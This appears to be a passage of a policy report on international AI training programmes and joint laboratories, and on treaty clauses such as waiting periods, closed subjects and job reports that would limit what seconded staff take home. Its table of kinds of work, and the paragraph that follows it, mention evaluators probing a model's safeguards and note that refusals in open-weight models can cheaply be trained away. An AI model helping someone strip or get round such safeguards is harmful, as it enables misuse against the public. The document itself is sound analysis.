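In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) drafted a treaty that would ban AI systems above a limit of 10^24 computing operations, well below the usual estimates for GPT-4. Under Article VII, the parties would cooperate so that "potential benefits from safe and beneficial artificial intelligence systems are distributed globally". The draft does not promise training, fellowships or joint laboratories. Miotti borrowed some principles from the NPT, but Article VII is much narrower than the NPT's commitment to exchange equipment and technical information. A country could receive its share of the benefits as cheap access to a model, without anybody there learning how to build one.

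The draft envisages an international agency that would research "highly powerful artificial intelligence systems" and how to control them. The agency's staff would understand systems that nobody else could legally build, and the draft has no rules about where they could work next. Under a limit on compute, a state that wanted to cheat would gain most from someone who knew how to train a strong model with fewer chips. Miotti expected such methods to improve and wanted the parties to review the limits every year.

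*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described two bodies that would bring more people into contact with advanced models. One of them, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it to countries that could not afford to build their own. Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, doubted that access alone would achieve much, so the Collaborative would also need to work on "building absorptive capacity through education and infrastructure". They warned that it might be hard to give so many countries the benefits "without diffusing dangerous AI technologies around the world". The warning is mainly about things that people can copy, such as weights, code and algorithms. But education would add to the risk, because a country with more absorptive capacity is better able to use what it receives.

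The other body, an AI Safety Project, would recruit leading researchers and give them computing power and access to companies' models. For this body, Ho and colleagues did consider what staff might learn. Participants might copy a model's weights, imitate the model by training another on its answers, or work out its design or training process and so "understand how it could be replicated". Both bodies are still proposals.

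Europe has produced the most detailed plans for a joint laboratory. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint from a Brussels think tank, proposed an institution that would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years. It would train its own large general-purpose models and study how to make AI trustworthy. The founding members would be European Union states, neighbouring states including Britain and Switzerland, and Canada. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI, and the Commission has since announced large computing sites and research grants. Morten Irgens and Holger Hoos, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, argued in Science|Business that none of this resembles CERN. They have a point, because a network of supercomputers does not bring researchers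 from different countries to work in one place.

Hoos also contributed to a plan with wider membership, which is likewise only a proposal. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025), published by an Oxford research group, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI expertise but too few resources to stay at the frontier alone. They would pool their chips, data and researchers to train frontier models, with the core work in a small number of shared facilities.

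Joint safety research already takes place, mostly between allies or between individual academics. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), the British and American AI safety institutes have tested models together, and an international network of such institutes has run a pilot exercise with shared software. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The American and Chinese governments have done much less together. They held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed that November to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither step put their engineers in the same laboratory.

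Basic training programmes exist too. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution, proposed by China, that encourages countries to cooperate on AI training and voluntary joint laboratories. China has since held workshops for foreign officials. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference with Chinese and foreign contributors, calls for countries to share evaluation tools and test models together. It also recommends helping countries to strengthen "their own research, development and production capabilities", which goes far beyond learning to test a model.

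Outside evaluators already examine some models before release, often remotely through an interface. An embedded evaluator would work inside the company and could see much more of how it trains and uses its models. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Both commitments are voluntary. Miotti's draft would move partway towards an international duty by having the parties negotiate rules for "investigation by independent evaluators within their borders".

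### Going home is often the purpose

Supporters of a CERN for AI see the return of staff to their home institutions as one of its attractions, whereas host governments came to see the return of nuclear trainees as a possible leak. The last of six reasons Irgens and Hoos give for CERN's success is that it brings scientists together for a time, "after which they return to their home institutions, research groups and companies", which they say spreads knowledge very effectively. Petropoulos and colleagues want partner countries to join early because this allows "knowledge transfer as scientists and engineers bring techniques back to their home institutions".

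A joint laboratory would find it politically hard to avoid sending trained staff home. A government that pays hundreds of millions of euros towards a laboratory in another country has to show its voters some benefit, such as engineers who return to start companies, teach students and advise ministries. If the laboratory kept its staff for life, many members would be paying for another country's technology industry.

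Yet Petropoulos and colleagues would also let the laboratory punish members for "unauthorized technology transfer", in serious cases by expelling them. Staff could therefore take home only approved techniques. The blueprint tries to separate these from the rest by putting sensitive programmes in a secure tier, with in-house teams and very little outside collaboration. Countries with partial membership would see only the less sensitive work.

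The tiers would make files easier to protect but would do less to protect what staff remember. One reason for having in-house teams is that scaling up large models requires "knowledge-building that only comes from dedicated teams working together long-term", which describes well how people acquire tacit knowledge. Staff in the secure part of the laboratory would have the most knowledge to take home, and since each programme would last five to seven years, many of them could be looking for new jobs at about the same time.

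The blueprint also includes "systems engineers", who would follow work across the institution and help programmes use each other's results. Petropoulos and colleagues compare them with staff at DARPA, the American defence research agency, which spent 7 to 9 per cent of its research budget on this function in 2017. Systems engineers would probably make the laboratory more productive. But division of labour limited what each British scientist learned at Los Alamos, whereas a systems engineer would work across such divisions and after several years could describe much of the laboratory's work.

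In the Oxford plan, the most important return of staff comes at the start. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that bridge powers could "call home" leading researchers, many of whom now work for American companies. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. Someone who left India at 22 and has spent thirty years in California would be counted, so the figure doesn't show how many would move. If enough of them did, the partnership would start with practical experience from the companies it hoped to catch.

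Under the plan, members would then share what the partnership developed, "not just patents but also collaboratively-developed industrial secrets". The plan includes secrets because frontier companies protect their methods mainly by keeping them secret. A member state could therefore learn the shared secrets lawfully, and its returning staff would know how to apply them.

### Five things a participant might learn

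"Training" covers at least five kinds of work with AI models. The table grades them by how close they bring a participant to developing new frontier models. Nobody has measured the harm from each, so the last column is a judgement.

| Work | Know-how the participant gains | What it needs at home | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using models | Choosing a model, writing good instructions, connecting it to data and other software | Paid access or an open-weight model, and an organisation with a use for it | Low, and mostly due to the model instead of the training |
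| Evaluating models | Writing test tasks, getting a model's best performance, looking for ways round its safeguards | Access to models, a few chips, and experts in fields such as biology or cybersecurity | Usually low, but serious for some tests of weapons or hacking skills |
| Adapting models | Further training on chosen examples or tasks, and building the graders for it | An open-weight model, anything from a few chips to thousands, and good data | Moderate, and within reach of small groups |
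| Training models from scratch | Preparing data, planning a large run from small experiments, finding faults during the run | Thousands of chips or more, a great deal of money and power, and a capable team | High where these are available, and slight elsewhere |
| Choosing research directions | Knowing which ideas failed, which deserve a large experiment, and why | The same resources, and enough authority to direct them | Highest when a close rival gains it, though the details date quickly |

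Less advanced training can be more dangerous. A country with no large computing centre can do little with an engineer who knows how to train a frontier model, but it could do more with someone who knows how to adapt an existing model. Developers usually train their open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests, but a person with modest skills and a few rented chips can often train the refusals away. Instructions for this are public, so a fellowship would add little. Teaching a model a difficult new skill, such as finding flaws in software, takes more experience because the results depend on well-designed tasks and graders.

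Few countries have the resources that trained staff would need to train frontier AI models. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. But a country's resources can change after its trainees return home. The EU plans five sites with more than 100,000 specialised chips each, and the Oxford partnership would pool computing capacity across its members. An engineer whose experience is of little use at home in 2026 might find a suitable employer there two years later, though some of that experience would by then be out of date.

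People who choose research directions may not need to know every method in detail. A senior visitor could learn a great deal in a few months, without writing any code, by attending the meetings where a company decides which experiments to fund. Job titles are therefore a poor guide to what someone will learn, since an "observer" at those meetings might learn more than an engineer who spends a year improving one piece of software.

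Most existing international programmes teach people to use or evaluate models. The Frontier AI Collaborative would mostly add teaching on how to adapt them, unless it developed its own frontier models, which Ho and colleagues left open. The European and Oxford plans would cover all five kinds of work. Embedded evaluators are harder to classify. Their task is to evaluate, but to check a company's safeguards properly they may need to know what it is training and plans to train next. An organisation with evaluators in two rival companies would learn about both companies' plans.

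### A pre-training secondee and an evaluation fellow

Suppose a frontier AI company hosts two foreign engineers for two years under an international agreement. One is seconded to the team that pre-trains its models, and the other is a fellow on the team that evaluates them. Both are able and honest, neither copies any files, and they go home in the same month.

The secondee has worked on the data for two generations of models. She knows why the team chose its data and how it noticed when a training run was going wrong. She knows less about the software that coordinates the chips, because a different group wrote it. She has also heard many decisions explained informally that the company's documents record only briefly.

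How useful this is at home depends on her next employer. If that employer is six months behind the company she left, it has already found or read about most of what she learned in her first eighteen months, and only her most recent lessons are new to it. A mid-range estimate is that better methods cut the compute needed to train a given model sixfold each year, so a six-month lead is equivalent to multiplying the employer's compute by at most about 2.4. An employer with 50,000 chips could then train a model that would otherwise have needed about 120,000.

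A laboratory that is two years behind could in principle learn from her whole stay. The gain would then be equivalent to multiplying its compute by at most six squared, or 36. With 1,000 chips, it could at best do what would otherwise have taken 36,000, still fewer than the stronger laboratory had before she arrived. The real gain would be far smaller, because she knows only part of the process and some of it is already public. So she could greatly improve a weak laboratory without bringing it near the frontier, while a smaller proportional gain might help a strong one catch up.

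During a staff member's second year, newer secrets replace many of those she learned in the first, so staying twice as long does not double the total. She also gets better at finding out why a training run has gone wrong, and that skill lasts longer.

The evaluation fellow has spent two years testing models, mostly through an interface. He can write tasks a model is unlikely to have seen, give it suitable tools, and judge whether a poor score means the model lacks a skill or the test was badly set up. He doesn't know what data the company used or how it ran the training. The calculation for the secondee hardly applies to him, because he has learned little that would reduce the compute needed to train a model.

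He can start work almost anywhere. In his first month at home, he could rent a few chips and test an open-weight model that local hospitals or banks are about to adopt. He may be the most useful person at his government's safety institute if it is newly founded.

He has still learned things that a developer would want. He knows what the company's unreleased models could do, and a rival can learn from this which approaches are worth pursuing, as rivals learned from OpenAI's o1 that reasoning models were. He also knows which internal tests predicted that a model would be useful, so if he joined a company that trains models, he would help it avoid improving scores that don't matter.

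For most countries, the evaluation fellowship is much safer to offer than the pre-training secondment. But a fellow who specialised in testing whether models could break into computer systems, and whose government already had a strong open-weight model and a hacking unit, might do more harm than a pre-training secondee who returned to a country with hardly any chips.

### When safety research teaches the danger

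Safety research seems a natural subject for cooperation because other countries also gain when one country's models become safer, but some of it also makes models perform better. Bucknall and colleagues call such effects "capability externalities". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers of the kind they prefer. Researchers who wanted models to follow human intentions did much of the early work on this method, which then helped turn language models that merely continued a text into popular chatbots. OpenAI and others published the method, but someone who had practised it on a safety team before chatbots became popular would have been very valuable to a company trying to build one.

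Tests for dangerous capabilities create a more direct problem. To find out whether a model can break into computers, a team sets up practice systems with known weaknesses, lets the model attack them, and writes a program that checks whether each attack worked. A developer who wants to use reinforcement learning to make a model better at hacking needs almost the same systems and program, and only has to reward successful attacks instead of counting them. An evaluator who can write good hacking tests has therefore learned part of how to train a model to hack.

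This overlap is smaller in biology, where a program cannot easily check whether a laboratory procedure would work, so evaluators depend more on written questions and expert marking. But the questions can be revealing, because a good test concentrates on the steps experts consider hardest. Bucknall and colleagues warn that evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks involve sensitive security information that could reach the other side. They see a similar risk in joint studies of how AI might attack a country's infrastructure, since the partners might need to know how it works and where it is weak.

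Anyone who checks dangerous work needs to understand it to some extent. This applies to nuclear inspection too, as Rudolf Rometsch's move from Eurochemic to the IAEA's safeguards department suggests. People designing a fellowship would need to decide how much understanding the checking requires.

Staff could learn most of the method for testing AI models without working on the most dangerous material. A test result shows what a model can do but reveals little about how the developer produced that ability. Many of the skills are also general, such as making sure that a model hasn't memorised the answers or deciding how many attempts to allow it, and fellows can learn these on harmless subjects. The danger is concentrated in a few subjects and in the most realistic tests, which a host could leave out.

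The access staff need also depends on the type of research. Ho and colleagues note that researchers can develop evaluations and look for weaknesses through an interface. Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, requires access to the model's weights and design. An older model may be enough for this work, and it contains fewer current secrets. Ho and colleagues also worried that an international project would draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most needed, and suggested that some could hold posts in both places. This would keep them close to the technology, but the people with the most recent knowledge from the companies would also spend part of their time with the project's foreign staff.

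Bucknall and colleagues compared four subjects on which rivals might cooperate and asked whether the work would advance AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or create chances for sabotage. They judged verification and shared protocols easier to cooperate on than evaluations and shared infrastructure. Verification means checking a claim, such as how much compute a training run used, and a specialist can learn to do that without learning how to carry out the run. Protocols mostly record what all the participants already know.

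Even verification can reveal sensitive information, because an inspector in a data centre might see what hardware it uses and how its owners protect it. Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that governments should avoid joint work on evaluations, and they did not try to weigh the benefits of each subject. Their ranking is a reasonable guide to where rivals could begin cooperating, though allies who already share intelligence could go further.

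### The case for sharing

If hosts considered only what visitors might take home, they would turn nearly everyone away, leaving many countries poorly prepared for models they can already download. The World Internet Conference report used public information up to August 2026 to assess 24 countries. Fewer than 40 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for tasks such as adversarial testing and safety audits, and only five had such arrangements for limiting what AI systems may do once in use. The assessment would miss any capacity that governments keep secret, but the gaps are probably real. Poorer countries were especially weak in technical testing.

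Training can help close these gaps, and the host benefits too. A badly tested system in one country can harm people in others, for example by helping criminals attack foreign banks. An evaluator who goes home and finds the problem first makes both countries safer. The evaluator's country could obtain the model with or without a fellowship, so refusing to train its staff would not keep the technology out of that country.

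Rivals have shared safety technology for similar reasons. Bucknall and colleagues describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Americans wanted Soviet weapons to be secure as well, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how an American bomb worked. The closest equivalents in AI would be ways of detecting a stolen model or checking a training run. Methods for making a model follow instructions more reliably are riskier to teach, because a reliable model is also better at harmful tasks.

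Sharing could also persuade governments to accept limits on AI, since few would give up a powerful technology in return for nothing. Ho and colleagues suggest offering access to a Collaborative's technology to states that agree to stricter regulation or restrict military AI. The NPT made a similar offer of peaceful nuclear technology.

The training that is safest to offer may not be what the most important states want. A country with little AI industry might welcome cheap access to models and a dozen trained evaluators. The bridge powers want to avoid relying on foreign models that a supplier could restrict or withdraw, and Abecassis and colleagues argue that these states need to build their own. Evaluation fellowships would not give them that independence. Places on a pre-training team might, but engineers could also bring home the most knowledge from that work.

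## Which treaty clauses could limit what trained people take home?

A treaty can attach conditions to a place on a pre-training team, but they work differently from conditions on equipment, which can be returned. In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear material and equipment to reserve the right to demand them back if the buyer left its safeguards agreement. A treaty clause can stop a state's next laboratory visit, month of model access or shipment of chips, but the state's engineers keep the skills they have already learned.

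Some treaty clauses can help. A secondee learns gradually, so the host can still decide what she sees next. She needs chips and colleagues to apply what she knows, and her knowledge goes out of date, so a state that misuses one secondee's training has something to lose if the host stops taking others. But no clause can undo the spread of facts that are useful by themselves, such as Iran's discovery that centrifuge assemblers need gloves.

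### Before anyone arrives

The most reliable limit is to exclude some subjects from the training a state's staff receive. A laboratory could open model evaluation to staff from every party but restrict pre-training and research planning to staff from a few. It could detect most breaches itself, since one of its own managers would have had to admit the wrong person. The limit also still works after a state leaves the treaty, because that state's staff never learned the excluded subjects.

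A treaty can also control who gets access to secrets. The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* of the OPCW, the body that inspects for chemical weapons, requires that a state get at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared for confidential information about its activities. A joint AI laboratory could give the same notice to whichever party had contributed the secrets. But vetting can only catch intentions that a person already has, and Khan may not have intended to take anything when he joined FDO.

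Releasing knowledge in stages would tie a party's access to its behaviour. A party might start with posts in evaluation and gain posts in pre-training after inspectors had checked its large data centres for two years. If it cheated, the next stage would stay closed. The American plan of 1946 would have ended by disclosing everything, leaving nothing to withhold. AI methods keep changing, so a laboratory would always have a newer generation to hold back. A patient government could still behave well until it reached the stage it wanted, and then cheat.

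### While they work there

Under the OPCW's rules, each job has a written description that specifies what confidential information its holder may see, and staff may share such information only with colleagues who need it. In an AI laboratory, these descriptions would have to cover meetings as well as files, because a person can learn a company's research plans by listening.

The laboratory could also share its results without sharing its methods. The treaty that let France into the centrifuge company ETC describes enrichment as "a service activity", separate from the technology behind it. An AI laboratory could similarly let its members use a finished model through an interface, or run their experiments for them, without showing them how it trained the model. The host could switch off the service if a member left.

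Computer records would reveal many breaches of these rules, as Google's did in Linwei Ding's case, but they would not capture what people say over lunch. The penalties are dismissal and, for copying files, prosecution. Staff of international organisations often have immunity from local courts, so a treaty needs a way to lift it, as the OPCW's director-general can in serious cases.

### After they leave

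Former OPCW staff must keep its secrets indefinitely, and they sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. If a state alleges a breach, the director-general must promptly investigate. These rules were written for inspectors, who have little reason to use a chemical company's secrets in their next job, whereas an AI researcher's next job might consist of using what they learned in the last one.

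What a secrecy duty covers also depends on its wording. The centrifuge partners' interim security agreement, printed in the Dutch government's Officiële bekendmakingen (1970), protected "classified information and documents". A later centrifuge agreement published by the UK government defines the technology to include "information and know-how". This broader wording would cover what a secondee remembers, but would not make a breach easier to detect.

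A waiting period is easier to check because it restricts which jobs people take rather than what they say. Since May 2024, Australia has required many former defence staff to get permission before working for a foreign military or government, with exemptions for countries such as the United States. According to the Australian Department of Defence, the length of the restriction depends on the person's former role, and the restriction should last until their knowledge has lost most of its value. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison.

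How long AI staff should have to wait before joining a recipient depends on how far behind the recipient is and how fast methods improve. If methods again improve sixfold a year, hiring someone who has waited s months helps a recipient t months behind at most as much as multiplying its compute by 6^((t−s)/12).

| How far behind the recipient is | No wait | 6-month wait | 12-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
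| 6 months | 2.4× | No gain | No gain |
| 12 months | 6× | 2.4× | No gain |
| 24 months | 36× | 15× | 6× |

To keep a rival from gaining by hiring a laboratory's former staff, a waiting period must last as long as the laboratory's lead over that rival, whatever the rate of progress. A year would therefore be enough against a close rival, but a distant one would still have much to gain. Some companies already pay for waiting periods. Google DeepMind, for example, has reportedly paid some of its British staff not to join rivals for up to a year. California's law against such agreements would be an obstacle for a laboratory there.

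A treaty could also require former staff to report their jobs. This would cost little, and it would address a problem GAO found in 1979: nobody was keeping track of America's nuclear trainees. It might also be easier to prove that someone filed a false report than that they leaked a secret.

Under the last kind of clause, the other parties punish the state by cutting off training places, model access or chips. They can do this without the departing state's help, so this kind of clause has the best chance of working after withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that leaves a treaty normally no longer has to carry it out, but the parties can agree that some duties continue. Those duties may bind the state in law, but its police and courts may still ignore them.

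| Clause | Who would detect a breach | Penalty | If the state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | The laboratory, if the person's plans are already visible | No place | Still keeps out those it refused |
| Closed subjects | The laboratory | Removal from the post | Still effective |
| Release in stages | Inspectors at the party's data centres | The next stage stays closed | Protects only the later stages |
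| Separate teams | The laboratory, from access records | Dismissal, or prosecution for copying | Protects what the person did not see |
| Results without methods | The laboratory, from access records | Loss of the service | The host can end the service |
| Confidentiality | Often nobody | Prosecution, if the person is within reach | Weak if the home state benefits |
| Waiting period | The laboratory, from job reports or public records | Prosecution, and loss of places for the state | Weak if the home state benefits |
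| Job reports | The laboratory, when a report is missing or false | Loss of places for the state | Reports would probably stop |
| Loss of further access | The other parties | The loss itself | Leaving triggers it |

### A model article

A short article for a joint laboratory could combine these clauses as follows.

1. The laboratory assesses every nominee individually and may not refuse anyone solely because of nationality.
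2. Each post has a written list of the data, code and meetings open to its holder. Posts in pre-training or research planning are restricted.
3. A party may fill restricted posts once inspectors have checked its large computing sites for two years. In any five-year period, its nominees may work in no more than half of the restricted teams.
4. Staff may not disclose restricted information, written or unwritten, until the laboratory releases it. They may use general skills and published results freely.
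5. For twelve months after leaving a restricted post, a person may not help anyone else train a frontier model, and the laboratory pays them if they cannot find other suitable work. For five years they may not do such work for a military or intelligence service, directly or through a contractor.
6. For those five years they report each year who employs them and who ultimately benefits from their work.
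7. Each party makes breaches of paragraphs 4 to 6 a crime and prosecutes them at another party's request. The laboratory lifts immunity in serious cases.
8. A party that benefits from a breach and does not end it within 60 days loses its restricted posts, its access to the laboratory's models and its right to buy advanced chips from other parties.
9. A party may leave on twelve months' notice. The losses in paragraph 8 begin on the day it gives notice. Paragraphs 4 to 7 continue to cover its former staff for five years after they leave their posts.
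10. Nothing in this article prevents anyone from leaving a country or returning to their own.

The limit in paragraph 3 is meant to stop a party from covering the whole field with a group of specialists, as the Argonne school encouraged governments to do. Paragraph 4 does not restrict general skill, because nobody could separate a researcher's judgement from the projects where she acquired it.

### A secondee recruited by a military programme

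Suppose a secondee spends two years working on pre-training data at the laboratory, then goes home to a country whose best developer is a year behind it. Three months later, her country's army asks her to help train a model for military use.

If she is reluctant, she can point to the article as a good reason to refuse, because accepting would be a crime at home and her country would lose its places. Moody suggested continuing education about proliferation for people with nuclear weapons expertise. Similar teaching for AI staff would help them recognise an offer like this, especially if it came through a private company.

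If she accepts, the army will probably give her a civilian job title. The laboratory might not find out until a former colleague mentions her real work or her annual report doesn't match public records. If that happens a year after she starts, the programme will already have had most of the benefit. When she joins, her knowledge will be equivalent to multiplying the programme's compute by at most 6^((12−3)/12), or about 3.8, and the true figure will be lower because she knows only about data. A year later, the lead she brought will be gone.

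The threat of prison would not do much to deter the secondee, because she is already at home and the government that would have to prosecute her is the one that hired her. In Australia, by contrast, the first person charged under the new law was accused of working for a foreign military. In April 2026 police charged a 25-year-old army reservist with working for Ukraine's armed forces as a drone operator without permission, according to EFE's *Australia imputa a un reservista por servir en el Ejército ucraniano* (2026). They searched a home in South Australia after he had returned from Ukraine. The charge was the first under the law, according to WorkSec (2026), an Australian security company, and no court had convicted him.

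The other parties would therefore have to rely on paragraph 8. If they invoked it, her country would lose every restricted post and its supply of imported chips. That might deter a government with many people still in the laboratory, but it would do little to deter one that had already decided to leave.

### A party that withdraws after five years

In the second case, a party has sent 40 people to the laboratory over five years, ten of them to restricted posts. It then gives notice of withdrawal. Nobody has broken a rule, and some of the ten have been home for years.

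A government's remaining staff lose access on the day it gives notice that it will leave the treaty. Without this rule, a government planning to leave could use the year of notice to move its best people into the jobs where they would learn the most. Notice periods are also easy to dispute. The NPT requires three months' notice, but in January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had served all but one day of the period in 1993.

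The departing party keeps its 40 trained people. Paragraph 3 has kept them out of half of the restricted teams, so their knowledge should have gaps, like the one the British had in plutonium metallurgy after Los Alamos. If the party declares paragraphs 4 to 7 void, the other parties can prosecute former staff who travel to their territory and can refuse to hire them, but neither measure affects anyone who stays at home.

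What a departing party can do next depends mostly on its own resources. If its computing capacity was inside the shared laboratory, it leaves with experienced staff and few machines. If it has tens of thousands of chips at home, the ten people from restricted posts could form the core of a national project, and any chips already bought from other parties would keep running. Those parties could have made inspections a condition of sale, but a departing state may expel the inspectors, so keeping the machines in the laboratory from the start would protect the other parties better.

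A party may stay to avoid losing access to the laboratory, if the laboratory remains ahead of what that party could build alone. Members would no longer have this reason to stay if the laboratory fell behind private companies.

### The right to leave

States have sometimes tried to keep know-how in the country by stopping people from leaving. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights limits this by giving everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. States may restrict that right only if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary for a purpose such as national security. Most states have ratified the Covenant, but China, which now controls the travel of some AI specialists, has signed but not ratified it.

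The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 27* (1999) allows only narrow restrictions on freedom of movement. A restriction must be the least intrusive measure that would work and may not discriminate by national origin. A state may not stop people from leaving merely because they know state secrets. People may also choose where they go, so a treaty could not require a secondee to return to the country that sent her. The host could not keep her permanently either, because the Committee sees few, if any, circumstances in which barring people from their own country would be reasonable.

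In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning to a rocket engineer. Arkadiy Bartik resigned from a state rocket agency in 1996 and asked for a passport the next year to visit his sick father in Germany. Russian officials refused to let him travel until 2001 because he had seen secret documents. The Court ruled that this violated the European Convention on Human Rights. It found no link between the ban and the protection of secrets, because Russia no longer censored letters or forbade contact with foreigners, so Bartik could have passed on what he knew without leaving. In a similar case in 2018, the Court again held that people could pass on secrets without travelling, according to a summary by Lexploria, a legal database. Russia had kept the restriction between the two rulings, and it left the Convention in 2022.

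The Court's argument is weaker for tacit knowledge. Bartik could have put a secret figure in a letter, but an engineer who has learned to rescue a failing training run would pass on much more by working beside a new team than by writing to it. A government could therefore argue that keeping her at home protects knowledge a letter would not reveal. Even so, a ban on all travel, which would stop even a visit to a parent like the one Bartik wanted to make, would be hard to justify when a ban on certain jobs would do. Paragraph 5 is much easier to defend because it restricts work but not travel, though a court might still object to five years without that kind of work.

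### Second-class training and slower research

Countries that pay for a joint laboratory will reasonably object if their engineers are allowed to test its models but not to help train them. India has long criticised the NPT as discriminatory, and a permanent division between states that build AI and states that check it would cause similar resentment. The article partly addresses this complaint by making access depend on inspections that any party can accept, and by applying waiting periods to the host's nationals too. The rules would still affect countries unequally, because a host with several frontier companies could teach its own citizens elsewhere, while a poorer country might have nowhere else to send its citizens.

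The restrictions would also slow the research. If OpenAI's staff had each seen only their own part of the system, they might have taken longer to find the single bug behind several of GPT-4.5's training faults. Good researchers may also refuse a job that requires a year away from frontier work afterwards. If the laboratory recruited only people whom no company wanted, the restrictions would protect secrets of little value.

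*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) looks to the biological laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens for ideas about running a secure AI laboratory. These laboratories offer useful lessons on controlling entry and responding to accidents, but they are designed to contain pathogens, and their scientists still leave with the techniques they have learned. An AI laboratory could similarly protect its model weights while its staff kept learning skills they could use elsewhere.

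It could limit the harm to research by restricting only a few posts and publishing most of its safety work. Separate teams make the most sense where members are rivals. Close allies might reasonably accept more leakage for faster progress.

### Ordinary hiring

A government that wants to avoid these rules can hire people through a company. Australia tightened its law after former military pilots worked for a South African flight school that taught Chinese pilots, according to The Hindu's *Australia toughens ban on training 'certain foreign militaries' after pilot case*. The United States alleged that the students were military pilots. Australian officials therefore look at who ultimately benefits from the work. One of them told Military Shop that the law could apply to a Boeing employee if Boeing were training pilots for India's government.

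Paragraphs 5 and 6 copy this approach, but the beneficiary is harder to identify in AI than in flight training, where instructors know whom they are teaching. An engineer might improve a general-purpose model for a private company that sells it to hospitals and later to an army, and she could truthfully report that she worked on neither contract.

A state could also ignore the laboratory and recruit from private companies, whose staff usually face weaker restrictions. If engineers in California can move to a foreign competitor within a week, strict rules for 50 secondees will make little difference to the total flow of know-how. Governments could extend the waiting period to private companies' most sensitive jobs, but this would restrict thousands of people who never agreed to work under a treaty. Without that extension, the laboratory's rules can limit only the additional know-how that the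 laboratory creates or brings together.

### When time and chips matter more

If a rival is a few months behind, most of the protection comes from know-how going out of date. A waiting period helps by keeping trained people away from the rival until its own staff have caught up, but secrecy duties lasting decades would add little.

A shortage of chips limits a state more than any promise by its former trainees. At the same sixfold rate of progress, halving the chips a recipient can use offsets as much of a returning employee's lead as a wait of nearly five months.

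*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agreement under which only countries that comply with international AI safeguards could import the most advanced chips. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each kind of dual-use equipment that nuclear suppliers control. Such an agreement would be easier to enforce than a secrecy duty, and it would still work after a state withdrew, because suppliers could stop selling.

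Belfield accepts that the case for his scheme would be much weaker if better algorithms greatly reduced the need for chips. Trained people bring home that kind of improvement, so their knowledge would gradually weaken the chip controls. The controls also do little against a state that makes its own advanced chips or has already bought enough of them.

The hardest case is a state that is a year or two behind and has plenty of chips. Its returning staff could still help it after a twelve-month wait, and no supplier could easily stop it from using what they knew. The other parties would have to decide before the training began whether to open restricted posts to that state at all.
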